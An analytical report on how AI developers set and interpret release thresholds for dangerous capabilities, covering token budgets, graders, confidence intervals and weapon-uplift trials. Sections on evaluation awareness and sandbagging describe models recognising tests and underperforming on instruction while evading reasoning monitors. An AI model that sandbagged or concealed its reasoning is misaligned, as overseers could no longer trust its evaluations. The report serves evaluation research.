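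A third option is to count how many runs succeed. Anthropic did this with a programming task from METR that it used to test autonomous work. A run succeeded if it scored at least 80%, and the threshold was a 20% success rate. Opus 4 crossed it, with 15 of 46 runs (33%) succeeding. Its median run scored 76.2%, so it would have fallen short if the rule had required the median run to succeed. Counting successes suits dangers that don't require the model to succeed every time.

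### When a released model crosses the line later

A model can become more dangerous after release even if its parameters never change. Users may find better prompts and build better tools, and together they will make far more attempts than the testers did. Google DeepMind warns that a newly discovered technique could show that a developer released a model without sufficient safeguards. As computation gets cheaper, an individual may also be able to afford a token budget that only a wealthy organisation could afford at release.

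AISI's figures allow a rough estimate of how fast this could happen. In its cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so if the success rate rises from 5% to 30%, each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the price of computation halves every year and an attacker's spending stays constant, the attacker's token budget doubles every year. A model released at 5% would then reach about 10% after one year, 16% after two and 21% after three, crossing a 20% threshold without better prompts or tools.

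A developer can allow for this with a safety margin or a retest date, and the two depend on each other. If it plans to retest after a year, it should set the release cut-off no higher than about 14.6%, which is 5.4 points below the danger line. If it retests every six months, as METR's template requires, half that margin would be enough to allow for cheaper computation. It would also need a margin for better techniques, which are much harder to predict because they can arrive all at once. For this reason, Bowen and colleagues recommend treating all test results as lower bounds and keeping a conservative margin.

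The retest should use the best tools and prompts available on that date, and the rule should state what happens if the model fails. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards or restrict access. It can't do this once it has released the weights, so the margin for an open-weight model has to cover all the improvement that might happen while people still use it. If a capability keeps rising with computation, the cut-off might have to be very low.

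### Models that recognise a test

Everything above assumes that the model does its best once testers have given it what it needs. A model that recognises a test might not do its best, and there is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves, and understood their purpose. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models read transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored above 0.75 on AUROC, a measure on which guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

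Models may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple statistical classifier to the internal activity of six models. The classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, with scores above 0.7. Testers who search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested will therefore probably undercount how often it recognizes a test.

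These remarks are also becoming more common. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found them in 27.7% of GPT-5.5's samples and 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in these tests was not substantial evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

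But Apollo was testing whether Astra would deceive people, and the same finding matters less for a capability test. Recognising a test undermines a capability score only if the model also has some reason to do badly. A set of virology questions looks like an exam, and a model that recognises it as one may try to score well. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. It made a similar assessment of Claude Opus 4.8.

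### Models that underperform on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A model could sandbag on its own or because someone trained it to fail dangerous-capability tests. Current models can do it when told to. OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and the accuracy of both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. If the cut-off had been 75%, that instruction would have moved both models from above it to below it.

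OpenAI also tested whether it would notice a model underperforming on purpose. When it told the models to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost none from either model on this test. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. Both models were following instructions, so the results are evidence about their ability and don't show that either has chosen to underperform in a real test. But a developer can't rule that out just because its monitors found nothing.

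Psychologists have a method for detecting people who fake memory problems, and researchers have tried it on models. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score about as well as chance. A score well below chance suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour answers in a particular position, right or wrong, rather than avoid the right ones. The method is also unlikely to catch a model that underperforms only slightly. Astra's reduced score of 68.9% was still far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

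Other checks look for the hidden ability itself. According to *Below-Chance Blindness*, researchers have recovered it by adding random noise to a model. Further training on similar tasks can also recover it, and Google DeepMind recommends active elicitation partly to check that nobody has altered the model to fail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set up a contest to test such methods. One team trained five models, some to underperform on tests and others as decoys, and a second team had to tell them apart. Because the first team knew which models were sandbagging, such a contest can measure how often a detection method misses a sandbagging model or wrongly flags another.

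Anthropic had another Claude model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate errors and unusually unhelpful answers, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Every developer could easily run this check. But it works only if the transcripts contain visible signs of these behaviors, and OpenAI's results for Astra suggest they will not always do so.

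A release rule can treat high and low scores differently because deliberate underperformance can only lower a score. A score above the threshold therefore still counts. A low score should permit release only if the model also passes checks that the developer chose in advance, including further training on similar tasks. If a check finds signs of deliberate failure, a wider margin won't fix the problem, because nobody knows how far the score understates the model's ability. The developer would have to discard the score and keep the protections in place until it has a test result it can trust.

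## How should answers be scored, and what result crosses the line?

Testers must score a model's answers before they can compare the model with a threshold. A program can check multiple-choice answers against a key, or test whether an attack on a test computer worked. A plan for several weeks of laboratory work is harder to score because there are many ways to get it right. Testers therefore write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, and ask human experts or another AI model to apply it.

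| Grader | Best suited to | Typical error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program | Multiple choice, code, simulated attacks | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form, or accepts a shortcut | Read a sample of the transcripts |
| Another model | Large numbers of long written answers | Favours long answers, or answers from related models | Have experts regrade a random sample |
| Human experts | A small number of long plans | Experts disagree, or grow stricter or more lenient over time | Have two experts grade the same plans separately |

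The choice of grader can affect what a test measures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, warns that automation can favour abilities that are "readily machine-scoreable" over the ones that matter. In biology, this could mean testing recall of facts instead of planning.

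### Can one model mark another's work?

*Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes how AISI tried this on a harmless task, writing instructions for genetically engineering a petunia to resist a pesticide. A grading model scored each answer from 0 to 10 against an expert rubric. It did this ten times per answer, and AISI used the median. A score of 5 or more meant that no essential part was missing, so the plan was feasible. On this measure, 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview were feasible.

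Experts then checked a small sample of the answers that the grading model had rated feasible, and downgraded more than 70% of them. The rubric required the plan to name one component explicitly, but the grading model often accepted a generic description. Marking each answer ten times couldn't correct this, because the error was systematic. If the sample was typical of o1-preview and every downgraded plan was unusable, o1-preview's share of feasible answers would fall from 86% to 26% or less.

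This check could find only answers the grading model scored too high. For a release threshold, the more dangerous error is a score that is too low, and Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that this happens when a valid method is missing from the rubric. A developer should therefore also have experts check some of the answers the grading model failed.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), reports better results for model graders. On 48 written biology answers, the best grading model's marks differed from the experts' by an average of 12% of the scale, compared with 19% for people with little training in biology. But the model's advantage was not statistically significant after adjusting for differences between individual graders. A single plain rubric generally worked best with the larger models, and more elaborate methods often made the grading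 worse. All 48 answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model, and the grading model might do less well with a leading model's more polished answers.

An average error of 12% matters little if the grader is sometimes too generous and sometimes too strict, because the errors largely cancel out over many answers. But if the grader is consistently 12 points too strict, a model that should score 65% gets 53% and falls below a 60% cut-off. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* reports that some studies have found consistent biases in grading models. They tend to give higher scores to longer answers, certain styles and keywords, and the work of models from their own family.

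*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that close agreement with human graders, which developers often cite to defend a grading model, isn't enough. When researchers test for differences using a model's uncorrected grades, they too often find differences that don't exist. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, this risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

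A grading model can agree closely with experts and still bias an uplift trial. Suppose it matches the experts' scores exactly, except that it gives long plans 5 extra points. People who have a chatbot will probably write longer plans than people who don't, so the grader would add uplift that isn't real. More consistent scoring would make this false difference look more convincing.

Arawjo recommends correcting the grades with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, experts regrade a random sample of the answers, and the tester adds the average gap between the two sets of grades to the model's overall average:

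Corrected average = model's average on all answers + average of (expert grade − model grade) on the sample

Suppose a grading model gives 300 answers an average of 62%, and experts regrade 50 of them and score them 4 points lower on average. The corrected average is 58%, which is below a cut-off of 60%. But if the gap between the model's and experts' scores has a standard deviation of 20 points across answers, the correction is uncertain by about 5 points, so the true average could still be above 60%. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 expert grades for this method and advises against using a grading model if its scores correlate too weakly with the experts' scores.

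### Blinding and agreement between experts

Expert graders may also give higher marks to plans they know came from people with the model, because they expect those plans to be better. The developer should remove names and group labels, shuffle the plans, and keep the graders from learning how close the result is to the threshold. Graders may still recognise a chatbot's style, so the developer can measure how well the blinding worked by asking them to guess which group each plan came from.

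At least two experts should mark the same plans without seeing each other's grades. The share of plans on which they agree can be misleading when most plans fail. Suppose each of two experts passes 10% of the plans and they agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 82% by chance, since both fail nearly everything. A common measure called Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

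The experts therefore agree more often than chance would predict, but by less than half of the possible margin. They disagree on 10% of the plans, the same share that each of them passed. The rule should state before grading starts whether a third expert settles these disagreements or the higher grade counts.

Rubrics change between trials too. Before comparing Claude Opus 4 with an earlier model, Anthropic had the consulting firm Deloitte rescore the earlier trial with its updated rubric. Otherwise, a stricter rubric could have made the newer model look less capable than it was.

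### Does one fatal mistake void a plan?

A plan can get most things right and still be useless, so in AISI's rubric any plan that lacks an essential part scores below 50%, however good the rest is. This is the right approach for estimating whether the plan would work as written, but it hides progress towards a working plan. In an example from Pencharz and colleagues, two plans that lack the same part both score 2 out of 10, but adding that part would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. AISI therefore also reports partial credit, which gives points for each correct element.

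Anthropic used both kinds of measure in a trial of Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, in which PhD-level experts wrote a demanding virology protocol. The scoring covered 18 possible critical failures, any one of which was designed to be serious enough that it would probably make a protocol unworkable. Anthropic registered in advance that it would consider the result an important signal if the model at least doubled the average score, or if protocols written with its help averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures. Those protocols averaged 5.8, which missed the second threshold.

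The second threshold is therefore very cautious. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, a group that averaged 4.5 failures per protocol would produce a flawless one about once in 180 attempts (0.75¹⁸). For half the protocols to be flawless, the average would have to fall to about 0.7. Real mistakes probably cluster in the weaker protocols, which would make flawless ones more common than this calculation suggests.

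*Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that participants in the model's virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures. That score would have been below the earlier threshold, but no participant produced a complete protocol.

Partial credit suits a rule-out test because a low score means the plan is far from working. A plan with a high score may still fail, but a developer shouldn't dismiss high scores just because every plan contained a fatal mistake. An attacker with more time or a more knowledgeable friend might find and correct the mistake.

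### Who has to prove what?

Suppose 2 of 10 novices complete a laboratory exercise with a search engine and 5 of 10 complete it with the model. The measured uplift is 30 percentage points, but groups this small often differ by chance. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 35% of such trials. The 95% confidence interval runs from −11 to +60 points. Ranges calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials.

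One developer withholds a model only if the uplift is statistically significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce such a gap less than 5% of the time. The uplift here is not significant, so the developer releases the model. Another developer releases a model only after showing that the uplift is below 15 points. It withholds the same model on the same evidence, because the uplift could be as high as 60 points.

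The first rule rewards bad testing, because a trial with few volunteers almost never produces a significant result. Under the second rule, a small trial leaves a wide interval and the developer can't release, so it has a reason to recruit more people. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with only eight people and found no sign of uplift. The trial would have counted as a pass under the first rule, but Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that it gave no strong evidence either way.

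Requiring evidence of safety holds back harmless models whose developers can't afford a large trial. If 20% of novices succeed without the model and the model gives them no help, a developer needs about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the uplift is below 15 percentage points. If the true uplift is 5 points, it needs about 215 in each group. This burden is reasonable when the potential harm is severe and irreversible. A developer that can't run a trial that large can still release the model under conditions, such as access for vetted users only.

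### Why the average is not enough

When the developer has to show safety, it should compare the threshold with the upper end of the range that fits the evidence, and not with the average. The calculation is easiest when a model never succeeds. By the same reasoning as for pass@k, a model with a true success rate of *p* fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

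upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The average success rate is 0% in every row. If the threshold is a 5% success rate, ten failures with no successes are far too little evidence to release the model, while 300 let a developer be fairly confident that the true rate is below the threshold.

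The gap is just as large when the model sometimes succeeds. One success in 10 trials gives an average of 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 39%. To rule out a rate of 20%, a developer needs 14 trials with no successes or 22 with one. It has to choose the number of trials in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding trials until the bound happened to fall below the threshold.

These figures assume independent trials. If a developer runs 10 tasks 30 times each and all 300 attempts fail, it can conclude that the model rarely solves those 10 tasks. It knows much less about the other tasks an attacker might need.

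NIST's *New Report* introduces AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider range of similar questions. The uncertainty interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it accounts for chance in which questions the designers chose. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A release threshold should normally use generalized accuracy, since attackers aren't limited to the questions in the test.

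NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates how much of the variation comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistent answers to the same question. If most of it comes from differences between questions, repeating them won't narrow the interval much, and the developer needs more questions. The method can give narrower intervals than a simple average, but only if its additional assumptions hold, and NIST wants evaluators to state those assumptions.

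### Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic ran a trial with a numerical threshold and published enough figures for outsiders to check the statistics. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

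Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing the average score with the model by the average score without it. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

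Opus 4's uplift is below 2.8, but the groups were very small. An approximate interval for a ratio comes from the relative uncertainty of the two averages. If *s* is the standard error of an average (the typical error from sampling so few people), *m* is the average and *R* is the ratio, then:

u = √[(s_control / m_control)² + (s_model / m_model)²]

95% interval = R ÷ e^(1.96u) to R × e^(1.96u)

Anthropic doesn't state what "±" means. If it is the standard deviation (the spread between participants), then with nine people per group, *s* is 13 ÷ √9, or 4.3 points, and *u* is about 0.19. The published averages give a ratio of 2.52, so the interval runs from 2.52 ÷ 1.44 to 2.52 × 1.44.

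| Meaning of "±" | Approximate 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.7 to 3.6 |
| 95% margin of error | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.5 |

The standard error is the least likely of these meanings, because it would imply a standard deviation of 39 points in the control group. That is close to the largest possible for scores that average 25%, and would require most people to have scored near 0% or near 100%. But Anthropic's limit of 2.8 is inside all three intervals, so the trial could not rule out an uplift above it. Even with the narrowest interval, a model whose true uplift was exactly 2.8 would produce a result of 2.52 or lower in more than a quarter of such trials.

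Anthropic reached the same conclusion without publishing an interval. It wrote that the result was "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out the danger, and it released Opus 4 with stronger protections. That was the right reading, but the written rule didn't require it. Under the same rule, another company could have released the model without the protections because 2.53 is less than 2.8. Anthropic would have needed about 110 people in each group to bring the upper end of the interval below 2.8, assuming the same averages and spread.

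The result for Sonnet 4 is more reassuring. If "±" is the standard deviation, the interval for its uplift runs from about 1.1 to 2.5, entirely below the limit. However, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released version.

All the participants also made critical mistakes. This is some evidence of safety, but even when none of the nine people in a group produces a workable plan, the true success rate could still be 28%.

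### A cut-off that nobody could reach

No model could have crossed the 5× threshold in this trial. The control group scored 25% and a perfect plan scores 100%, so the highest possible uplift was 4×. A fivefold uplift is possible only if the control group scores 20% or less.

Anthropic gave an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define it. If it means the difference between the two average scores, the largest possible value was 75 points, so this criterion was also out of reach and the trial could not have shown significant additional risk. If it means that the group with the model must score at least 80%, the criterion could be met. That score corresponds to an uplift of 3.2 times and is 17 points above Opus 4's score.

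A developer can avoid this by running a small pilot to estimate the control group's score and checking that a very capable model could reach every cut-off. The rule should already include a substitute cut-off in case the control group does much better than expected in the main trial.

### Ratios and differences

A ratio depends heavily on the control group's success rate. A rise from 1% to 5% is a fivefold uplift but adds 4 percentage points, while a rise from 40% to 80% is twofold and adds 40. If these were real chances of completing an attack, the model that produced the second rise would be far more dangerous. In Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm, the added harm from existing attempts depends on the difference between the success rates with and without the model.

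The best argument for using ratios is that a test is usually easier than the real task. If everyone's real chance of success were a hundredth of their test score, a rise from 25% to 63% on the test would mean a real rise from 0.25% to 0.63%. The ratio would be the same, but the difference would be a hundred times smaller. But nobody knows whether the real chance is the same fraction of the test score for both groups, and a rubric score isn't a probability.

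Anthropic's virology trials illustrate how the choice can affect a comparison between models.

| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the model | 49.8% | 66.8% |
| Control score, calculated from the uplift | 27.4% | 33.9% |
| Ratio | 1.82× | 1.97× |
| Difference | 22 points | 33 points |

The ratio rose by 8%, while the difference rose by almost half. The control group in the second trial had four days instead of two and scored higher, which limited the rise in the ratio. Anthropic was right to compare each model with its own control group. But giving everyone more time also lowered the largest possible ratio from 3.7 to 2.9, while the registered threshold stayed at 2.

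Opus 4.5 would have reached that threshold if the group with the model had scored 67.8% instead of 66.8%. This one-point difference is much smaller than the likely disagreement between two graders, so the result is best treated as a tie.

A developer could set a limit for each measure and require protections if the upper bound on either one exceeds its limit. It should also fix the time allowed, because changing the time can change the ratio even if the model stays the same.

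### Rules with three zones

With a single cut-off, a tiny difference in score can change the decision. A rule with three zones suits uncertain evidence better. Anthropic used such a rule for its two long virology tasks, with a rule-out line at 50%, a rule-in line at 80% and further study for scores in between.

Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, above the rule-in line, and 72% on the second, in the middle zone. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the middle zone. Anthropic correctly noted that Sonnet 4 was below the rule-in threshold, but that didn't rule out the danger. Ruling it out required other evidence, including the planning trial and Deloitte's interviews with the model, in which experts noted some improvement but not enough to increase harm significantly.

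The two scores weren't directly comparable either. Anthropic took the best of five scores for the first task and used pass@5 for the second. A model can raise its best score through partial credit without ever completing a task. Applying the same 50% and 80% lines to both measures is defensible only if the developer has checked that each line represents the same level of danger on both.

The zones also need to allow for chance. On a test of 50 independent pass-or-fail tasks, the upper bound is below 50% only if the model passes at most 18 tasks (36%), and the lower bound is above 80% only if it passes at least 45 (90%). Any result from 19 to 44 would lead to further study. With 200 tasks, the limits would be about 43% and 85%, so a narrower range of scores would lead to further study.

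A three-zone rule must also state what happens during the further study. If the developer may release the model without protections in the meantime, the middle zone amounts to a pass. If it must keep the protections on until the study is done, it has a reason to finish. The rule also needs a deadline and a named follow-up test. Otherwise, the developer could run one study after another until it got a favourable result.

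### What happens when there are many tests

Developers run many tests at once, which raises the chance that at least one gives a misleading result. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of eight independent tests, it has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result must meet a threshold of about 0.6% to count as significant. Dev and colleagues used this correction when they compared 20 combinations of grading model and method.

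The correction for multiple tests can do harm in a release decision. If the rule requires statistically significant evidence of danger, a warning that would arise by chance only 1% of the time would count if it came from a single test but not if it came from one of eight. A developer could then make danger harder to detect by adding irrelevant tests.

When the developer has to prove safety instead, the need for a correction depends on how the rule combines the results. If the model must pass all eight tests, no correction is needed, because a model that is dangerous on one of them has at most a 5% chance of passing that test by luck. If passing any one test is enough, a model that is dangerous on all eight has a 34% chance of release. The rule should therefore require a pass on every test that covers a separate route to harm. This will hold back some harmless models, but the developer can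 hold back fewer by making each test larger.

### What the current guidance covers

Proper statistics are still unusual in AI testing. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. Arawjo's own simulations suggest that some popular methods, including the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the same data, give unreliable intervals with fewer than 100 items. The resulting software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and every group in Anthropic's planning trial was smaller than that.

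Governments have begun to publish advice. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft guide to voluntary practices for choosing and running a test and for analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on it in July with a guide that recommends calculating in advance how many questions a test needs, reporting an interval with each score, and checking model graders against human ones. The network also considers preregistration best practice.

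The guide recommends that testers improve their prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another, because prompts tuned to the final questions can inflate the score. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final score, which would leave only 12 to 18 in a 60-question test. This is a problem for small tests because even if a model failed all of 15 questions, its true success rate could be as high as 18%. A developer that wants to rule out a rare ability therefore has to write several times as many questions as it will use for the final score.

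The Network's guide doesn't cover trials with human participants or how to interpret results. A developer could follow all of its advice, publish an interval that extends well past the danger line, and still release the model because the average was below the line. Only the release threshold can prevent this, by stating which end of the interval to compare with the line.

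## What have trials with human participants found?

Amazon has run one of the largest trials of whether an AI model helps people plan attacks, and it wrote the whole decision rule beforehand. Gupta and colleagues asked people with a little scientific training to plan a fictional attack, some with a pre-release model and some with only a search engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which tool had been used. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and only the radiological plans met the main criterion for dangerous uplift.

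### Who took part in Amazon's trial

Participants needed little or no relevant education. For the radiological scenario, they had to have passed at least one college course that covered radiation, and they could be studying for a physics degree but could not have finished one. The nuclear scenario had no minimum requirement because its main danger was the theft and smuggling of material, which ordinary courses don't teach.

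Gupta and colleagues excluded complete beginners because beginners could not act on technical advice. They excluded people with more training than the participants partly because, they argued, existing expertise would inflate the measured uplift. This reason is weak, since a control group with the same training would have the same expertise. They also argued that most safety frameworks are concerned with novices, which is a better reason. But OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concern experts, and the trial provides no evidence about them.

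Of more than 7,000 people invited, over 2,000 registered and 527 produced usable plans. Each scenario had three groups of 35 to 49 people:

| Group | Day 1 (six hours) | Day 2 (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Write a plan without the model | Revise it with the model |
| Control only | Write a plan without the model | – |
| Treatment only | Write a plan with the model | – |

This design separates two kinds of help. Generative uplift is help in writing a plan from scratch, measured by comparing the treatment-only plans with all the plans that people wrote without the model on the first day. Revisionist uplift is help in improving an existing plan, measured by comparing each crossover participant's second version with their first. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the measured revisionist uplift includes any improvement that four more hours with only a search engine might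 have produced.

Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan, and another expert joined if they disagreed widely. The graders scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, and estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and cause mass casualties. To keep the graders blind, staff removed any phrase that mentioned the model.

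### The rule and the results

The main criterion is material uplift, which requires at least one of the experts' measures to improve by at least 10% of its scale, for example by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The improvement must also be statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of measures. Both conditions have to hold for generative and for revisionist uplift.

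There are three further criteria:

- **Expert-level instruction:** experts rate at least 10% of the plans written with the model as equivalent to the teaching of someone with a PhD.
- **Actionable guidance:** in more than 70% of the plans written with the model, the model gave at least one piece of technical instruction.
- **Reliability:** the plans' average estimated chances of success are higher than the success rate of real plots in the past.

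Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model provides uplift only if it meets all four criteria. The figures in brackets in the table are the thresholds for the reliability criterion.

| Scenario | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Actionable guidance | Chance of delivery | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 97.8% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 96% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
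| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 96% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 97% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

The model met the criteria for expert-level instruction and actionable guidance in all four scenarios, so neither criterion affected the outcome. The guidance criterion is very easy to meet because a program looks for one instructional keyword, such as "steps", and one technical keyword, such as "gram", both of which would appear in a bread recipe.

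Amazon then trained the model further on the kinds of request that had produced the radiological uplift and updated its content moderation system. In a retest under the same rule, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Gupta and colleagues give no scores or number of participants for the retest, so readers can't judge whether it was large enough to detect uplift.

### How easily could the rule miss a dangerous model?

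Requiring a model to meet every criterion makes a finding of danger less likely. If a dangerous model had an 80% chance of meeting each of three demanding conditions (generative uplift, revisionist uplift and reliability) and the results were independent, it would meet all three only 51% of the time. In practice the results would be correlated, which would raise that figure, but never above the chance of meeting the hardest condition.

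Correcting for multiple measures also makes uplift harder to detect. A chemical or biological plan can receive 29 scores: three technical and two operational scores for each of five stages, plus four for the whole plan. If the correction covered all 29, a result would have to be significant at about the 0.17% level. With 45 people in the treatment group, 90 in the comparison group and a standard deviation of 20 points, that would require a gain of about 11 points. A model with a true gain of exactly 10 points, the amount defined as material under the rule, would produce a significant result on any one measure only about a third of the time. The chance of detecting uplift would be higher if it occurred on several measures. According to Gupta and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students, likewise found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correction.

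The results marked "No" therefore don't prove safety. The chemical plans improved on some operational measures when participants revised them with the model, and the gain was close to the threshold. If the rule instead required the upper end of the interval to be below 10 points, the observed gain would have to be below about 4 points, assuming the same group size and spread.

The reliability criterion has a different problem, which is that its thresholds vary with how often past attempts failed, according to databases of real plots and thefts. Attackers actually used the chemical in 214 of 387 chemical plots, so the threshold for delivery is 55%. Only 3 of 42 radiological plots got that far, so the threshold is 7%. A plan with a 20% chance of delivering its weapon would therefore exceed the radiological threshold but fall far below the chemical one. If the radiological thresholds had applied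 to every scenario, all four would have met this criterion, though the biological plans only just. The thresholds therefore explain part of the contrast between radiological weapons and the rest. But the radiological plans also stood out on the material-uplift criterion, which uses the same 10% threshold for every scenario.

The paper is inconsistent about some of its thresholds. The note under its main results table sets the reliability threshold at 70%, but the text gives 70% as the threshold for actionable guidance, and an appendix sets the reliability thresholds by scenario. No scenario would have come close to a 70% reliability threshold. The group sizes in the same table add up to 531, not 527.

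A more important discrepancy concerns the radiological finding. The rule requires both generative and revisionist uplift, but the paper reports only significant generative uplift for the radiological plans. If the revisionist comparison failed, these plans did not meet the rule as written. Amazon cautiously treated them as over the threshold. Still, readers cannot tell from the paper exactly which rule Amazon applied, and writing the rule in advance should make that clear.

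### RAND's planning study

The best-known earlier trial of attack planning is much smaller. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. Each team member could spend up to 80 hours on the work over seven weeks. Experts' ratings of the plans' viability did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64).

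The study could have detected only a very large effect. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, even with the teams split as evenly as possible, the average team with a chatbot would have had to outscore about 94% of the teams without one. The chatbots also dated from the summer of 2023. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the findings should not be considered conclusive and were more useful as a guide to designing better studies.

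### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested this, run by the non-profit Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. 76 of them had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants any technique or told them which materials to use.

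The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Whether this counts as evidence of safety depends on how a rule defines uplift. In percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7, so a rule that allowed up to 15 points of uplift would clear the models. As a ratio, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means a rule that forbade a doubling of the success rate could not clear them. The ratio is the better guide here because success was so rare in both groups that tripling the rate from 6.6% would have added only 13 points.

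Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, far more than did. At the actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasts were that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it.

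The models seemed to help people get further. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In growing cells, 68.8% of this group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and they finished about six days sooner. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more useful for designing the next trial than for deciding whether to release a model.

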